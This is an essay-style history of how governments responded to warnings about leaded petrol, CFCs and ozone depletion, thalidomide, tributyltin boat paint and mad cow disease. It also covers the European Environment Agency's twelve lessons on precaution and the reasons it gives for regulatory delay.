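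The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked GM whether it had considered this. Thomas Midgley, GM's chief chemist, replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been ..." (quoted in Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923.

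GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, under terms that let the industry review and approve drafts. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, refused to take part. He wanted "absolute proof" that the public would be safe before anyone sold the product.

Workers who made the concentrated additive began dying in September 1923. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) counts seven deaths at GM and DuPont plants over the next year, which outsiders thought were unrelated accidents. In late October 1924, five men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week, after hallucinations and violent fits. Another 35 or so had severe symptoms. Estimates of total deaths across all the plants range from about a dozen to at least 19.

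New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines published the results of its animal tests the day after the fifth refinery death, and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Critics pointed out that the Bureau had tested few animals for a short time, in well-ventilated cages where dust could not collect.

The deaths made leaded petrol a national controversy, but they were weak evidence of the fuel's effect on the public, who would breathe much lower concentrations of lead for much longer. The companies were justified in drawing that distinction, but they had almost no data to support their claim that the public was safe.

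### The 1925 conference and the return to sale

On 20 May 1925, more than 100 people from industry and public health met in Washington for less than seven hours to discuss leaded petrol. Much of the argument was about who had to prove what. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of sales should have been long enough to reveal any poisoning. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive.

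Hayhurst's argument would have been sound for a poison that acts quickly, but Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought only long and careful study could justify calling leaded petrol safe.

Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. The companies also maintained that nothing else would work, although Midgley had recommended alcohol for the same purpose in 1921. A Commerce Department report printed days before the conference noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol in fuel. The organisers had planned to discuss alternatives but dropped the subject.

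That omission mattered because a good substitute reduces C, the cost of a restriction, in the decision rule p > C/H. But the substitutes had drawbacks. Alcohol had to make up 10–20% of the fuel, and estimates of its price ranged from 10 cents to $2 a gallon. Benzene, another option, was a known bone-marrow poison.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of six medical experts investigated. It had about seven months and relied on a study of 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. Some had slightly damaged red blood cells and had stored a little lead, but none had obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the government regulated the product properly.

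The committee also warned that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that longer exposure might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but sales resumed and the investigation lapsed. Ethyl agreed to the maximum concentration that the Public Health Service recommended, but no binding regulation followed. The committee's conclusion was defensible for the men it had studied. The worse mistake was returning the product to sale without the follow-up that could have shown the conclusion to be wrong.

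### Kehoe's rule

For the next 40 years, the companies that made and sold the additive funded all the research on it. Most of that work came from Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who was Ethyl's medical director and also ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and GM had paid to establish. His rule was to presume lead in petrol safe until someone showed that it did harm.

According to Kovarik, Kehoe supported this presumption with four claims: that the body absorbs lead naturally, that it has ways of coping with lead, that lead is harmless below a threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold. From experiments on volunteers, Kehoe put the threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor would notice symptoms.

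To show that lead was natural, he first compared workers who handled the additive with other men at the same plant, and found lead in both groups. Critics objected that everyone in the plant might have inhaled it. He then went to a remote farming village in Mexico and found lead in the villagers, their food and their utensils. He concluded that ordinary amounts were harmless, although he had shown only that they were common.

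Presuming a product safe until it is proven harmful can work if someone is looking for the harm. With leaded petrol, almost nobody outside the industry had money to look, and Kehoe's laboratory looked mainly for overt illness in adults. In 1943 the doctor Randolph Byers reported behavioural problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered him research funding and threatened to sue when he refused it. He did not continue the work. Governments abroad relied on the same few people. A British committee cleared leaded petrol in 1930 after taking advice from Kehoe and the US Surgeon General.

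### Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. Patterson was working out the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium decays into, but lead from the air, water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed very strict methods for keeping it out. Earlier researchers had not, and had mistaken contamination for the natural background level.

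Patterson published his conclusions about human exposure to lead in 1965. Kehoe reviewed the paper and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish his argument. Patterson and his colleagues also measured lead in dated layers of Greenland ice, in deep-sea fish and in ancient mummies. They concluded that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure* (Rice, 1990) cites a later estimate of 500 times for bone.

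Patterson's results explained why Kehoe's comparisons had failed. The Mexican villagers were contaminated too, so Kehoe had never had an unexposed group. But the results did not show that ordinary exposure injured anyone. Patterson suspected that it did, and he told a Senate hearing in 1966 that harm was likely to increase continuously with dose, but testing that idea required measuring people's health.

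### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead affected children who had never had symptoms. Blood tests were little use because they show only recent exposure, but lead stays in bone and teeth, so he could measure past exposure in the milk teeth that children shed. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, his pilot study of 109 milk teeth from Philadelphia found an average of 51 parts per million of lead in inner-city teeth and 11 in suburban ones.

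His team then collected teeth from young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. The high-lead group did significantly worse on an intelligence test and on measures of attention, and of speech and hearing. None of 39 other variables explained the differences. Teachers had also rated the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed, and reported more problems at each higher level of lead.

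The Environmental Defense Fund puts the IQ difference at four points, while Needleman and Gee say five. A shift that small would be hard to notice in one child but has large effects across a population. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. Lowering the average to 95 raises that share to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%.

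The study compared only the children with the highest and lowest lead levels, and could not show when they had absorbed the lead or how much of it came from petrol. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating data, and a law firm representing Ethyl prompted a second inquiry in 1991. Neither inquiry upheld the accusations.

Later studies are better evidence than any verdict on Needleman. Rice describes one that followed children from birth. The group whose umbilical cord blood averaged 14.6 µg/dL of lead scored four to seven points lower on tests of infant development than the group averaging 1.8. A study in Edinburgh found that ability declined steadily as blood lead rose from about 5 to 25 µg/dL, with no sign of a safe threshold. Some studies found no effect, but most agreed with Needleman.

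### Catalytic converters or health?

The United States decided to reduce lead in petrol six years before Needleman published his main study. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in several other pollutants from cars. Carmakers planned to meet the targets with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so the EPA issued a rule to make lead-free petrol available for new cars.

The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a separate health rule in December 1973 to reduce the average lead content of all petrol from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009), written by two of the officials who drafted the rule, gives two reasons for not relying on catalytic converters alone. Older cars would burn leaded petrol for years, and someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead.

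The health case for the EPA's rule rested on studies linking traffic to lead in roadside dust, and lead in dust to lead in children's blood. The EPA chose not to rely on Patterson's work, partly because it could not tie his results to a specific amount of lead in petrol. Many public health experts opposed the rule because they feared it would divert attention from lead paint, and the federal health secretary saw "no firm evidence" that lead from petrol harmed the public.

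The industry also objected to the cost. It advertised that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. It said up to 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one closure attributed to the regulation. Judges first struck the regulation down, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld it and reversed Kehoe's rule, holding that the law allowed the EPA to act before anyone had proved harm.

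Converters ensured that leaded petrol would eventually stop selling, while the health rule made lead levels fall sooner. In 1985, ten years after the first converter-equipped cars, 40% of the petrol sold in the United States was still leaded. The EPA then cut the permitted average from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1 within six months. Both rules were reducing lead at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate more precisely. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

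West Germany cut the lead in its petrol on health grounds in 1972 and 1976, well before it adopted catalytic converters. Britain, which had Europe's largest additive factory, moved more slowly. It ruled out lead-free petrol in 1981 but changed its policy two years later, after a public campaign about children's health. Germany, meanwhile, had decided it needed converters to protect its forests from air pollution. With both governments in favour, the European Community agreed in 1985 that every member state must offer unleaded petrol by October 1989. Nigel Haigh, writing in Needleman and Gee's chapter, doubts that the agreement would have come so quickly without concern for both children's health and forests.

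The United States banned the last sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, though it exempted aircraft, racing cars and some other uses. Most EU sales ended in 2000. Poorer countries took longer. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's announcement *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021. The first US health rule came 51 years after Clark's warning letter of 1922 and eight years after Patterson's 1965 paper. Sales ended worldwide 99 years after Clark's letter.

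### How much harm did the lead do?

The Nation (2000) calculated that about 68 million young children in the United States had toxic exposures to lead from petrol alone between 1927 and 1987. The figure counts exposures, not injuries, and depends on what level is considered toxic. US health officials lowered their level of concern for children's blood lead from 60 µg/dL in the 1960s to 10 µg/dL in the early 1990s. Annual national surveys of blood lead began only in 1976, so exposure in earlier decades has to be reconstructed.

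UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, and cites studies suggesting that the fuel lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points. The death estimate compares the real world with one that still uses leaded petrol, so it depends on how much fuel that world would burn and how strongly lead affects heart disease and stroke. The main uncertainty about the IQ figure is how much lead the children had absorbed, which varied greatly between countries.

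Other estimates cover lead from all sources, including paint, pipes and food cans. An analysis of seven groups of children, which Needleman and Gee cite, found that IQ fell by about six points as blood lead rose from below 1 µg/dL to 10, and by less from 10 to 20. The average American child had 13.7 µg/dL in 1976, so a loss within UNEP's range is plausible for that generation, although petrol did not cause all of it. These estimates are difficult mainly because children exposed to more lead often have other disadvantages, and statistical adjustment may remove too little or too much of the effect of those disadvantages.

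Deaths from acute poisoning are easier to attribute to lead. Lanphear (2007), in *The Conquest of Lead Poisoning*, writes that in the 1960s US hospitals admitted thousands of children a year with brain disease caused by lead, and about one in four died. In the decade before he wrote, only one child died of overt lead poisoning. Most of the earlier cases came from paint, so petrol can account for only a small share of them. Hospital records also miss children whose lead poisoning was never diagnosed.

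## Which warnings were acted on early, and what did that achieve?

Thomas Midgley, the GM chemist who promoted leaded petrol, developed CFCs in 1928 as an alternative to the toxic or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. In 1974, scientists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The US government banned most CFC spray cans within four years, before anyone had measured any damage.

In two smaller cases, an American official kept the drug thalidomide off the US market while European doctors were prescribing it, and France restricted a toxic ship paint after its oyster harvests failed.

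### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet (UV) radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground and rain does not wash them out, so they gradually drift up into the stratosphere. There, UV radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

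Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can react again. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way, so small amounts of CFCs do a lot of damage.

Ozone loss over Antarctica is much faster, through a process nobody foresaw in 1974. In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, explains that chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles in ways that enable ozone destruction. Reactions on the particles convert stable chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks once sunlight returns in spring.

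### From the 1974 paper to the aerosol bans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their theory that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere in *Nature* in June 1974. They had good evidence for parts of it. Laboratories had measured the main reactions, and James Lovelock, a British scientist, had found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere. But nobody had yet detected CFCs in the stratosphere or any loss of ozone.

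A 1976 review by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. It estimated that continued emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%. It also advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements before regulating. In 1977 Congress gave the EPA power to act against anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health or welfare, so the agency did not have to prove that damage had occurred. The US banned non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978. Sweden, Canada and Norway introduced similar bans, while the European Community agreed only to a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity.

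Under the rule p > C/H, this was an easy decision. Manufacturers could replace CFC propellants with cheap hydrocarbons or sell pump sprays and roll-ons, and many American consumers had already stopped buying aerosols. The cost of a ban, C, was therefore small, so even a modest probability of serious harm justified one.

CFCs had no ready substitutes in refrigeration, air conditioning, foams and solvents, and regulators left these uses largely unrestricted. The EPA proposed limits on them in 1980 but did not pursue the limits under the Reagan administration. World production of CFCs began to rise again in the early 1980s.

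The science also seemed to become less alarming. The National Academy's estimate of eventual ozone loss rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Officials who relied on the latest estimate would have had good reason to worry less just before the worst news arrived.

### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on ozone but did not limit any chemical. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had thinned drastically each spring. The October average had fallen by more than a third, from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. At ground-level pressure, this is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone shrinking from about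 three millimetres thick to less than two.

The station had recorded ozone since the 1950s as part of general research on the atmosphere, not to watch for damage from CFCs. The European Environment Agency calls the discovery of the ozone hole "essentially serendipitous" and considers it poor evidence for the value of deliberate monitoring. NASA's satellite had also measured the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors.

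The Antarctic ozone hole proved that ozone could disappear quickly, but not that CFCs were responsible. Some scientists suspected changes in the winds, and others suspected the solar cycle. None of the models governments relied on had predicted the hole, which was as much a reason to doubt the models as to fear CFCs. Negotiators therefore largely set Antarctica aside and argued about the long-term global forecasts, which showed an ozone loss of a few per cent if emissions stayed constant and considerably more if they kept growing.

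On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, and developing countries received an extra ten years. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole released their first results, which showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was highest. Governments had signed before they had this evidence, the strongest that chlorine was the cause.

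The halving would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer. But the treaty required regular reviews of its limits against new science, and governments tightened them quickly. A scientific panel reported in 1988 that ozone had also declined over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people live. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. By then governments were acting to prevent a known harm, whereas they had introduced the aerosol bans in response to a theory.

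One group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The parties addressed this risk-risk trade-off in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. According to the UN-linked assessment *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, HFCs would otherwise have added 0.28–0.44 °C of warming by 2100, and the amendment should limit their contribution to about 0.04 °C.

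### The "world avoided"

To estimate what the Montreal Protocol achieved, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and increased production of them by 3% a year, doubling it about every 23 years. Their model included interactions between chemistry, radiation and air movement, which matter because ozone loss cools the stratosphere and changes its circulation.

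By 2020 the simulated world had 17% less ozone than in 1980, and by 2065 it had 67% less. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost zero within five years. The air there had become cold enough for the same kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

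The extra UV radiation would have harmed plants as well as people, and stunted plants absorb less carbon dioxide. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) simulated this effect in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. Assuming the same 3% growth in ozone-depleting chemicals, they estimated that plants and soils would hold 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. That would add 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and cause 0.5–1.0 °C of warming. The ranges are wide partly because little is known about how plants would respond. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, a UN panel's review, reports that biologically damaging UV-B rises by about 400% over the century in the simulation, and stresses the large uncertainties.

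CFCs are also greenhouse gases. The University of Exeter's *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming, research shows* puts the warming from this direct effect at 1.7 °C by 2100 and the warming from the effect through plants at 0.8 °C, for a total of 2.5 °C. The direct effect is uncertain too, because losing ozone has a cooling effect that climate models do not reproduce well.

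The physics in these simulations is more convincing than their political assumptions. As Eos points out, the scenario assumes that there was no treaty and that people never learned CFCs were harmful, but consumers had turned against CFC aerosols and several governments had banned them years before Montreal. Even without the treaty, countries would surely have acted once ozone had visibly collapsed. Young, quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, hopes that "we never would have reached the catastrophic world" in the model.

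Without the Montreal Protocol, a later treaty is a more realistic alternative than no treaty at all, so saying that the Protocol saved two-thirds of the ozone layer overstates its effect. Acting in 1987 rather than 1997 still had a large benefit. With 3% annual growth, a ten-year delay would have left annual production about a third higher when controls began, and the additional decade of emissions would have persisted for 50 years or more.

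Estimates for the recent past require less speculation about what governments would have done. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* estimates that without the treaty, the UV Index, the scale used in sunburn forecasts, would have risen by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 across the latitudes where most people live. No one can identify the people who avoided skin cancer because of the treaty, which is one reason successful prevention can look like a false alarm.

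### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) publish a scientific assessment every four years. The latest full assessment, published in 2022, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026.

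The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The difference was mainly due to weather, as an unusually strong polar vortex in 2026 created a larger area of very cold air. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at its peak. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, told NOAA that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

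Chemical measurements show the trend more clearly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole appeared.

One setback came after 2012, when the concentration of CFC-11, one of the main banned chemicals, declined more slowly than expected. Researchers traced this partly to eastern China, where factories had probably resumed production, and emissions later fell again. A legal exemption may be harder to deal with. The treaty lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators expected only 0.5% to escape and production to decline. According to a *Nature Communications* study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6%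 leaks, and the chemicals' use as raw materials grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

The study estimates that these emissions could delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by seven years, until about 2073. That implies recovery in about 2066 without them, whereas the 2022 assessment gives 2040. The two evidently measure recovery differently, so the seven-year delay is more informative than the final date.

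### Heeded, but also late

Whether ozone counts as a success depends on which action ends the warning lag.

| Action on CFCs | Year | Lag from the 1974 paper |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on most aerosol uses | 1978 | 4 years |
| Montreal Protocol signed | 1987 | 13 years |
| Industrial countries' phase-out deadline | 1996 | 22 years |
| Developing countries' phase-out deadline | 2010 | 36 years |

Even 22 years is quick compared with the response to asbestos or leaded petrol, and governments acted before ozone loss had caused large numbers of cancers. They were too late to prevent the Antarctic hole, which was already forming around 1980, and several generations will live with it because CFCs last so long. The four-year lag covers only the uses that were easy to give up, so 13 years is a fairer figure for the first serious attempt to control the problem worldwide.

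### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an exceptionally safe sedative. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

A 1938 law required a manufacturer to show that a drug was safe, but allowed it to start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and returned Merrell's application for thalidomide as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She did so repeatedly, despite frequent calls and visits from Merrell. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide. She asked Merrell about it, and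 then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe limb malformations, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug within days. By then, it had injured an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases. Some were caused by tablets obtained abroad, and others by the millions of tablets that Merrell had distributed to doctors for supposed trials. The FDA did not control such trials at the time.

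It is hard to say how many American children Kelsey saved. Multiplying the West German toll by the larger US population would exaggerate it, because Germans could buy the drug for four years, much of that time without a prescription. Merrell hoped to launch in early 1961, so American sales might have lasted less than a year before Lenz's discovery. Even so, many more children would probably have been injured if the drug had been approved.

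Kelsey had a warning that thalidomide might cause nerve damage, and a law that let her hold the manufacturer responsible for missing evidence. There was no warning of birth defects until Lenz and others reported them. West Germany and Britain required no comparable proof of safety before sale, so someone there had to build a case against the drug, and the evidence came from children it had already injured.

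### France and tributyltin

Tributyltin (TBT) is a tin compound that paint makers added to boat coatings to kill barnacles and algae. It worked very well, and boat owners were using it widely by the 1970s. From about 1976, oysters in Arcachon Bay, a French oyster-farming area crowded with pleasure boats, failed to reproduce normally, and adults grew thick, deformed shells. The annual harvest fell from its usual 10,000–15,000 tonnes to about 3,000 in 1981. Claude Alzieu, a French marine scientist, later estimated the losses at 880 million francs.

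French scientists found the worst oyster deformities near moored boats and reproduced them with TBT in the laboratory. They could not rule out every other cause, but in January 1982 the government restricted TBT paint on boats shorter than 25 metres. Young oysters settled successfully that year, deformities declined over the next few years, and the harvest recovered. This rapid improvement was good evidence that TBT had been responsible. Britain restricted the paint in 1987 and the United States did so in 1988.

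France restricted TBT about six years after the oyster failures began, and the delay had already caused its farmers heavy losses. The restriction exempted large ships. TBT proved more persistent than scientists had assumed, and the European Environment Agency notes that nobody had expected it to accumulate in top predators. Tiny concentrations caused female sea snails to grow male sex organs, which in some species left them unable to breed. An international ban covering large ships took effect only in 2008, 26 years after the French restriction.

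### What made early action possible?

Several conditions could explain these successes, including visible harm, available substitutes, a small number of producers and an existing legal power to act. We cannot tell which of these mattered from a few cases chosen because they went well, but we can check each one against hazards where it was present and action still came late.

Visible harm is the weakest of the four. The refinery deaths of 1924 did not keep leaded petrol off the market for long, and the CFC aerosol bans came when no harm was visible. A distinctive injury helps people find the cause. Lenz could connect thalidomide to malformed limbs within a few years of its launch because such malformations were normally very rare. But finding a cause does not guarantee action, as the history of asbestos shows.

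A small number of producers makes it easier to negotiate with an industry, but also easier for the industry to organise against regulation. Monsanto was the main US producer of PCBs, and a few companies controlled the lead additive. What producers stood to gain or lose seems to matter more than how many there were. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and it could expect to profit from selling the replacements. DuPont also made the lead additive, so it was not simply a more responsible company than the others.

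The legal power to refuse a drug helped Kelsey, but the FDA had the same power under the same 1938 law when it approved DES for use in pregnancy in 1947. Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale, yet it allowed thalidomide onto the market in 1961 and did not withdraw it until March 1962, about three months after West Germany did. Such power is useful only if officials are prepared to use it. It also doesn't have to exist when the warning arrives, since Congress created the EPA's authority over CFCs three years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

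The evidence that substitutes helped bring about early action is better, because it includes comparisons between uses of the same chemical. With both CFCs and TBT, action came first where the chemical was easier to give up. Governments knew the same things about CFCs in spray cans as about CFCs in refrigerators, but they banned their use in spray cans many years earlier. Owners of small boats could easily return to copper-based paints, while shipping companies relied on TBT to save fuel and avoid repainting, and they kept using it for another quarter of a century.

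A good substitute makes a warning easier to act on, but regulators also have to believe the warning and be willing to overrule those who gain from ignoring it. Asbestos remained profitable long after substitutes existed, and many doctors still believed in DES after the 1953 trial, even though the alternative was to prescribe nothing.

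## What did the European Environment Agency conclude from its cases?

The European Environment Agency also tried to explain why governments act late in its two volumes, which are the source of many of the case histories so far. It drew twelve lessons for regulators and proposed several causes of delay. The lessons and proposed causes both depend on which cases the editors picked and whom they asked to write about them.

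### How the agency made the two volumes

For the 2001 volume the agency commissioned 14 case studies, on subjects from fisheries and X-rays to asbestos, the ozone layer and mad cow disease. It asked the authors four questions:

1. When was the first credible scientific warning?
2. What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when?
3. What were the resulting costs and benefits?
4. What can later decision-makers learn?

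The authors had to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

A team of editors then drew lessons from the answers, starting with a framework they already had. The European Environment Agency explains that the framework came from an earlier European project on technological risk, and that the editors used the cases to test and elaborate the project's points. One of the editors, Andy Stirling, had written the project's summary report. The editors used only material from the case studies, so every lesson has some historical basis, but people who start with a theory tend to find examples of it.

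The 2013 volume added 20 cases. Its editors took advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health specialists co-founded by Irving Selikoff, the doctor who had examined asbestos insulation workers. This time there were seven questions, and outside experts again reviewed the chapters. The agency explains in the introduction that some cases were long-known hazards such as mercury and tobacco smoke, while others were newer technologies whose dangers scientists still disputed. Only five of the 34 cases in the two volumes describe precautionary action, including France's 1999 ban on the insecticide Gaucho and the European ban on growth hormones for cattle.

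### The twelve lessons

| What regulators should do | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Look harder for harm | 1. Allow for ignorance as well as risk and uncertainty. 2. Monitor health and the environment over the long term. 3. Search for blind spots in the science. 4. Combine disciplines. 5. Check how people use a product in practice. |
| Question the need for the product | 6. Examine its claimed benefits as well as its risks. 7. Compare alternatives, and avoid relying on a single technology. |
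| Listen to more people | 8. Use the knowledge of workers, users and neighbours. 9. Take account of different groups' values. |
| Stay able to act | 10. Keep independent of interested parties. 11. Remove institutional obstacles. 12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern instead of analysing forever. |

The case of MTBE shows why the agency wanted assessors from several disciplines. Oil companies added this chemical to petrol as a substitute for lead. The experts who assessed it knew about engines and air pollution, but information was already available that MTBE also persists in groundwater and makes it taste and smell unpleasant. US regulators also underestimated how much petrol leaks from storage tanks at filling stations.

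Radiation protection offers an early model for the lesson on claimed benefits. By the 1950s people were using radiation to fit children's shoes, remove hair and treat ringworm. The international body for radiological protection responded with the principle that every exposure needs a justification.

Lay knowledge can be useful. Swedish farmers, for example, knew how to keep animals healthy without routine antibiotics, and some controlled antibiotic use before the law required it. But personal experience can also mislead. Some asbestos workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the company Christmas party as evidence that the dust was harmless, although those who were sick or had died were not there.

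Most of the lessons are about finding out more, but the twelfth is that regulators should not wait to act until they have done so. In 1969 a British committee chaired by Michael Swann recommended restricting antibiotics in animal feed and wrote that "the cry for more research" should not hold up the restrictions. Its advice later lost influence, and nobody followed up its concerns about antibiotic resistance until the 1990s.

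Research on the collapse of bird populations around the North American Great Lakes made action harder. The more scientists studied the collapse, the more possible causes they found, which weakened the case against any one chemical. The agency says this problem arises when scientists start with an injury and look for its cause, whereas a broader search for the effects of a particular chemical usually adds reasons for caution. It also thinks regulators may keep restricting a suspected chemical until research resolves the doubts. That is reasonable if the restriction costs little, but the agency's lessons offer little guidance on when to stop looking and act.

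### Why research misses hazards

The agency's first explanation for delay is that research is biased towards missing hazards. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, Grandjean lists 13 features of research that can distort a study of a hazard, and thinks ten of them mainly hide real effects. If researchers record exposure inaccurately, for example, some exposed people end up in the unexposed group and the difference between the groups shrinks. The other three, including journals' preference for positive findings, mainly produce false positives. These counts don't measure the overall bias, however, because a single unrecognised difference between the groups can distort a study more than several small inaccuracies.

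Two of the ten are statistical conventions. Besides the 5% limit on false positives, researchers usually plan studies with a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they are looking for. The second rate is four times the first, but the number of each kind of error also depends on how many suspected hazards are real. If researchers test 1,000 suspected hazards and 500 are real, they will miss 100 and wrongly report 25. If only 100 are real, they will miss 20 and wrongly report 45. The two kinds of error are equally common when one suspicion in five is correct.

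Many studies are too small to meet the 20% target. If studies have a 50% chance of missing a real effect, they miss more effects than they falsely report whenever more than one in 11 suspected effects is real. Wildlife monitoring can miss even more. Grandjean cites an estimate that surveys would fail to detect 55% of precipitous declines in polar bears and between 72% and 90% of those in various whales.

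Researchers also keep returning to the same chemicals. Grandjean and colleagues searched 78 journals from 2000 to 2009 and found 8,926 links between articles and lead. The 13 widely produced chemicals that the EPA considered most in need of study had 352 such links in total, and five had none. Grandjean, who has published many papers on lead and mercury, blames career incentives, because established methods produce publishable results quickly. Some of the repetition was useful because opponents of regulation kept disputing the earlier findings.

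### Britain and mad cow disease

With BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, the British government reassured the public about possible harms that nobody had looked for, even in a weak study.

Cattle caught BSE mainly from feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In 1979 an official commission recommended minimum standards for the plants that processed animal remains. Later that year a new government withdrew the proposed rules because it considered them an unnecessary burden on industry. The agency accepts that the rules might not have prevented the epidemic.

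After officials identified BSE in 1986, the Ministry of Agriculture waited about 17 months to tell the Department of Health, and then did so only because it needed the department's agreement to leave visibly sick cattle in the human food supply. In 1988 an expert committee thought there might be scientific grounds for banning all cattle brains from food, but considered a ban not politically feasible. When the government later ordered slaughterhouses to separate the riskiest offal from meat, many ignored the rules.

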